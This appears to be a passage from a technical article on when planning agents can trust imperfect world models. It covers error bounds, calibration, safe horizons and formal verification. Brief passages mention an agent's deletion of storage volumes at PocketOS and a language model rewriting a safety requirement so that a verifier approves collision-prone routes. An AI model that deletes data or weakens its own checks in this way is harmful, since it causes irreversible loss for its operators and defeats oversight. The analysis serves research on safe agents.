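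The simulation lemma limits the model error in one policy's return to ε·H(H − 1)/2 when rewards are between 0 and 1. The model's estimate might be too low for the reference and too high for the candidate, so the rule doubles this limit to ε·H(H − 1). For a ten-step plan, that is 90ε.

| Error in the model, ε | Predicted advantage | Model error, 90ε | Estimation error | Margin | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
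| 0.01 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Accept |
| 0.02 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.2 | −0.5 | Don't accept |

With these numbers, the candidate passes if ε is below about 0.014. Longer plans need a much better model. At H = 100 the multiplier is 9,900, but the advantage can't exceed 100, so no plan passes once ε reaches about 0.01.

A plan with a negative margin may still be good. If the predicted advantage is larger than the estimation error but smaller than the estimation error and model error combined, the plan is promising, and the agent should collect more evidence about the model. If the predicted advantage is smaller than the estimation error, the agent can run more rollouts. By the paper's formula, reducing the estimation error to 0.2 with 95% confidence takes about 15,000 pairs of ten-step rollouts. That is easy with a simple simulator but not with a model that takes seconds to generate each video.

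An agent that replans won't follow the whole candidate plan, so Zhu and colleagues also give a version of the test for single actions. It compares taking a new action now and then following the reference with following the reference throughout. The multiplier depends on the number of steps left. With five left, it is 5 × 4 = 20, so the plan that failed with ε = 0.02 would pass with a margin of 0.9. If the agent applies this test at every step and the error bounds hold in every situation it could reach, its average return is guaranteed to be at least as high as the reference's, though a single episode can still turn out worse.

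### What the evidence costs

The rule needs an upper limit on ε, and nobody can calculate that from the model alone. Zhu and colleagues obtain one by taking every action in every state n times and counting the results. With D states, m state-action pairs and confidence 1 − α, the difference between the counts and the true probabilities is at most

√( (D ln 2 + ln(4m/α)) / (2n) )

If there are 10 states with two actions each, and the agent needs an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, it has to collect about 71,500 samples for each of the 20 state-action pairs. That is 1.43 million samples for a world much simpler than a board game. The 0.01 bound applies if the agent plans with the counts themselves. If it plans with another model, it has to add the largest difference between that model's predictions and the counts to the bound.

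Halving the error takes four times as many samples. A better formula could reduce the total but not change this relationship, because the number of samples any reliable test needs grows with the inverse square of the difference it has to detect. For example, the paper's lower bound implies that an agent needs at least 1,650 trials to tell whether an action succeeds 51% or 49% of the time, if it accepts a 5% risk of mistaking either rate for the other.

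The agent can reuse the same samples for any number of decisions, including plans it thinks of after seeing the counts, because the counts bound the model's error regardless of how the planner uses the model. In one simulated test, a shared set of 664 samples was enough for 200 decisions. Testing each decision separately took 350,400 samples, partly because each test had to be stricter to keep the total risk the same.

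The guarantee assumes that the agent can sample any action from any state. A simulator allows this, but a warehouse robot can't put itself in every possible situation 71,500 times. The guarantee also assumes that the transition probabilities stay the same. If they may have drifted by 0.005 since the robot took its samples, it has to add this to ε. The accepted plan in the table would then have an error of 0.015 and a margin of −0.05.

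An agent can do without a model guarantee by testing both policies in the real environment. If the candidate beats the reference by an average of 1.5 over 267 pairs of ten-step episodes, it is better with 95% confidence, whatever the model predicts. Each such comparison takes 5,340 steps, so sampling the whole world takes fewer steps overall only if the agent makes more than roughly 270 of these decisions. But the agent has to carry out the untested plan 267 times, which the model was meant to help it avoid.

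### Learning from past decisions

A cheaper method sets the allowance for model error using earlier decisions whose results are known. Statisticians call it *split conformal prediction*.

1. Engineers collect past decisions that they didn't use to train the model. For each one, they need the predicted advantage and the true advantage.
2. They calculate how far apart the two were and sort these errors from smallest to largest.
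3. For 90% confidence with 99 past decisions, they take the 90th smallest error.
4. The agent uses that number as the model error for the next decision.

If the 90th smallest error is 0.8, a plan with a predicted advantage of 1.5 and an estimation error of 0.2 passes with a margin of 0.5. The agent doesn't need to know ε, and the number of states doesn't matter. In the fuller version, the engineers first estimate the error for each decision, possibly using disagreement between predictions, and calibrate only the part that this estimate misses. Harder decisions then get a larger allowance.

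The method assumes that the decisions are *exchangeable*, which means that their order carries no information. The next error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has at most a 10% chance of being larger than the 90th smallest of the earlier ones. At 95% confidence, the engineers need at least 19 past decisions, because with fewer, even the largest past error isn't a safe enough limit.

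The 10% is the chance that a new decision's error exceeds the allowance, counting both accepted and rejected plans. If the agent accepts only one plan in five, all the failures could be among the accepted plans, and half of the accepted plans could be harmful. This is a serious possibility for a planner, because searching for the highest predicted return tends to select overrated plans.

The engineers also have to know the true advantage of each past decision, which usually requires knowing what the rejected option would have done. This is practical for a benchmark with an answer key, but PocketOS had no set of past storage volume deletions on which to calibrate its agent.

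### When the agent starts to act differently

Exchangeability can fail even if the world and the model stay the same, because a new policy may produce a different mix of easy and hard predictions. Mittal and Gupta (2026) measured this in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, using 192 recorded steps from a real robot arm picking things up, pushing them and folding cloth. A released world model predicted a compressed description of the next camera image. They calibrated it on samples that favoured small movements, then tested it on samples that favoured large ones, which the model predicts less accurately.

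| Total variation distance between the two mixtures | Correct result within the 90% range | After reweighting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 90.2% | 90.3% |
| 25% | 81.6% | 90.6% |
| 46% | 69.0% | 91.8% |
| 64% | 55.0% | 90.9% |

Reweighting the calibration records fixed the problem. If a kind of movement is five times as common under the new policy as in the calibration data, each record of it counts five times as much. These weights were estimated with a classifier trained to distinguish situations in the old mixture from those in the new one. The classifier needs data on the situations and actions, but not their results.

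Reweighting works only if the same action in the same situation has the same distribution of results as before. The old data must also include every kind of action that the new policy takes, since no weight can make up for missing records. Even with some overlap, reweighting reduces the effective sample size. With the largest shift, 500 calibration records were equivalent to only about 73. Capping every weight at 5 increased the effective sample size, but coverage fell to 83.8%.

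Mittal and Gupta created the shift by resampling recorded steps and gave the classifier the one feature that mattered. An engineer deploying a new planner has to discover which features matter. The results also cover only single steps. The weight for a whole plan is the product of the weights for its steps, so it can become extreme.

A planner can instead keep to states where its calibration applies. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) describes a controller that surrounds each predicted state with a region sized according to errors on held-out data. The controller accepts a plan only if all these regions stay within the part of the state space that contains most of the calibration examples, so it rejects unfamiliar shortcuts, including good ones.

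### Tests of the acceptance rule

Zhu and colleagues tested decision-specific acceptance in 240 small simulated worlds, each with 16 states and four actions, using plans of 4, 8 or 12 steps. An agent that accepted every plan with a positive predicted advantage did harm in 5.10% of 11,520 decisions. Taking the error into account reduced this to 0.30%. The strict certificate based on counting sometimes rejected every plan when there were few samples, because its formula requires so many. At 95% confidence, no 12-step plan in a world of this size can pass until the agent has nearly 1,200 samples of every state-action pair.

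They then used the calibrated version with language-model agents, which Qian and colleagues had found to be poor judges of when to use a simulator. In each test, the agent had to call the right software function with the right arguments. It wrote a call, and the world model Qwen-AgentWorld proposed a revision and predicted its consequences. The researchers compared several rules for choosing between the original and the revision. The table gives success rates for an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta.

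| Rule | BFCL v4 | API-Bank | NexusRaven |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never use the world model | 69.1% | 65.0% | 56.3% |
| Always accept its revision | 22.5% | 66.7% | 63.2% |
| Accept if its confidence is at least 0.70 | 35.1% | 88.6% | 82.4% |
| Dual-Frontier | 78.1% | 98.6% | 98.1% |

Always accepting the revision greatly lowered the success rate on BFCL v4, a test of function calling, but raised it slightly on API-Bank and more on NexusRaven. With another small model, Qwen3-8B, always accepting lowered the success rate on all three. The same world model can therefore help one agent and harm another on the same benchmark, which supports judging each revision separately.

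The figures for Dual-Frontier itself are harder to accept because they are inconsistent. On BFCL v4, it accepted 55.6% of the revisions and kept the agent's own call for the other 44.4% of requests. The revisions were correct for 22.5% of all requests. Even if Dual-Frontier accepted every correct revision and every call it kept was right, its success rate could be at most 22.5 + 44.4 = 66.9%, but the paper reports 78.1%. The confidence rule has the same problem, since it accepted 99.5% of revisions and so could have succeeded at most 23.0% of the time. All the rules were supposed to choose between the same two calls, so either some of the figures or the description of the test must be wrong.

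The comparison also gives Dual-Frontier an advantage, because it was calibrated with the correct answers to a fifth of the requests, while the simpler rules had fixed thresholds. A threshold of 0.70 let through 99.5% of revisions, and one chosen using the same answers might have done better. The simulated worlds are therefore better evidence for Dual-Frontier than the function-calling benchmarks.

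Confidence thresholds are easy to add to an existing agent. In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026), the agent drafts an action and a world model predicts its result. The agent then chooses its final action, seeing the prediction only if the model's confidence is above a threshold. This can keep unreliable predictions away from the agent, but the threshold doesn't guarantee anything unless someone has measured how often predictions above it are wrong.

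### How far ahead a model is safe to use

Dual-Frontier checks whether a model is accurate enough for a given plan, while *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* examines how far ahead an agent can plan with a model of given accuracy. Almost any imperfect model ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, so the latter paper rules out only reversals larger than c, in which one policy is better by more than c in reality and the other is better by more than c in the model.

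The planning distance here is the *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and the total variation distance between the model and reality is never more than ε, no reversal is larger than c as long as the effective horizon is at most

[1 + c + √((1 − c)² + 4c/ε)] / 2

With c = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is (2 + √400)/2 = 11.

| Error in the model, ε | Longest safe effective horizon for c = 1 | Highest safe γ |
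| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 11 | 0.909 |
| 0.001 | 32.6 | 0.969 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 0.990 |

The proof uses Lobel and Parr's version of the simulation lemma. For a reversal to be larger than c, the model's errors about the two policies must add up to more than 2c, so at least one error must be larger than c. The safe horizon is the point at which the largest possible error in a policy's return reaches c.

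At any longer horizon, some models with the same ε are unsafe. For example, suppose a machine earns a point per step until it breaks. One of its two buttons is harmless and the other has a 1% chance of permanently breaking it each time it is pressed, but the model has them swapped. At an effective horizon of 11, always pressing the harmless button earns 11 points on average and always pressing the other earns 10, while the model predicts the opposite. At an effective horizon of 100, the difference is almost 50 points.

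Even within the safe horizon, an agent can lose more than c if the model predicts only a small advantage for the worse policy. Suppose one button is harmless and the other breaks the machine 1.6% of the time, but the model predicts 1% for the harmless button and 0.6% for the dangerous one. Neither prediction is off by more than 0.01. At a horizon of 11, the model predicts that the dangerous button will earn 0.38 points more than the harmless one, but it actually earns 1.52 less. This doesn't meet the definition of a reversal larger than 1, because the predicted advantage is too small. Dual-Frontier's rule would reject the switch to the dangerous button, because an advantage of 0.38 is too small to cover the possible model error.

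The safe horizon applies to every policy, so an agent doesn't need to recalculate it for each plan. But the limit on ε has to hold for every action in every state, including those the agent has never tried. If the agent's estimate for a single untested door is 0.95 and the true probability is 0.3, ε is at least 0.65. With c = 1, the safe effective horizon is then only 2.2. The theorem also assumes finitely many states and actions.

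*World Models in Pieces*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that no agent can be equally reliable for every goal in a complex environment. Its method certifies individual transitions, such as opening an important door, by giving the agent specially designed tasks and inferring its predictions from its behaviour. The paper proves that these implied predictions are close to the truth for transitions that pass. The agent can then rely on them for a plan that needs only those transitions, even if its model is poor elsewhere.

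### Models that a verifier can check

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes building verification into the world model from the start. This is a research agenda, and nobody has built the whole system. The proposal combines methods that learn from data with *model checking*, in which a program examines a model's possible behaviours and either proves that a requirement holds or finds a counterexample.

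In Delgrange's main example, a warehouse robot must eventually deliver a package and always avoid collisions. Software turns this formal requirement into a reward, so the robot learns to pursue the same goal the verifier checks. The robot also learns a simplified model of the warehouse that is small enough to verify, and an estimate of how much the model differs from reality in each area.

That estimate matters most when the robot finds a shortcut. Suppose the robot has trained mainly in the central corridor and finds a route it has rarely used. The model predicts the shortcut is fast and safe because the robot has never seen the forklifts that drive through it. An ordinary planner would take the shortcut. The verifier should instead mark the route as uncertified and either send the robot to collect data or keep it in the corridor.

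Delgrange suggests *safe policy improvement* for deciding when a new policy is acceptable. The agent considers every model that fits its data and changes its policy only if the new one is better under all of them. For the delivery robot in the lobby, the door is worth trying if it is open more than two thirds of the time. If the robot has found it open on 15 of 20 visits, its best estimate is 75%, but the data fit any probability from about 51% to 91%, at 95% confidence, so the robot keeps using the corridor. After finding it open on 150 of 200 visits, the robot has the same best estimate, but the range is about 68% to 81%, so it can switch.

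This is practical for one door but not for a large environment, where the agent would have to consider too many models. Delgrange, Raphaël Avalos and Willem Röpke developed a version for neural networks in *Deep SPI* (2025). It keeps each new policy close to the last one and trains the world model so that its internal description stays useful for choosing actions. On Atari games it matched and often beat PPO, a standard learning method. However, the main algorithm doesn't plan with its world model. DreamSPI, a version that does, showed some promise but needed too much data.

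The agenda also covers situations the model has never represented, such as a newly blocked corridor. A language model would describe the changed warehouse in a short program that a model checker can read. The checker would look for violations of the requirement, and the language model would use any counterexamples to revise the program. The robot would then use the result to plan a small part of the task, and new observations would start the next round.

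A model checker can prove that the robot never hits a forklift in the program, but the proof is worthless if the program leaves out the forklifts. The verified programs that Schwoebel and colleagues use are exact where the rules are known, but a robot in a changing warehouse has to infer the rules from what it observes. The guarantee therefore depends on the estimate of how far the model differs from reality. Delgrange acknowledges that current estimates are often too cautious and usually assume either a fixed set of data or a fully explored environment. Neither assumption holds for a robot whose policy keeps changing.

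Verification can also be too slow to repeat after every revision. A language model that rewrites the requirement along with the program may gradually change what the robot is supposed to do. If "always avoid collisions" becomes "avoid collisions in the corridor", the verifier can correctly approve a route that could hit forklifts outside the corridor.
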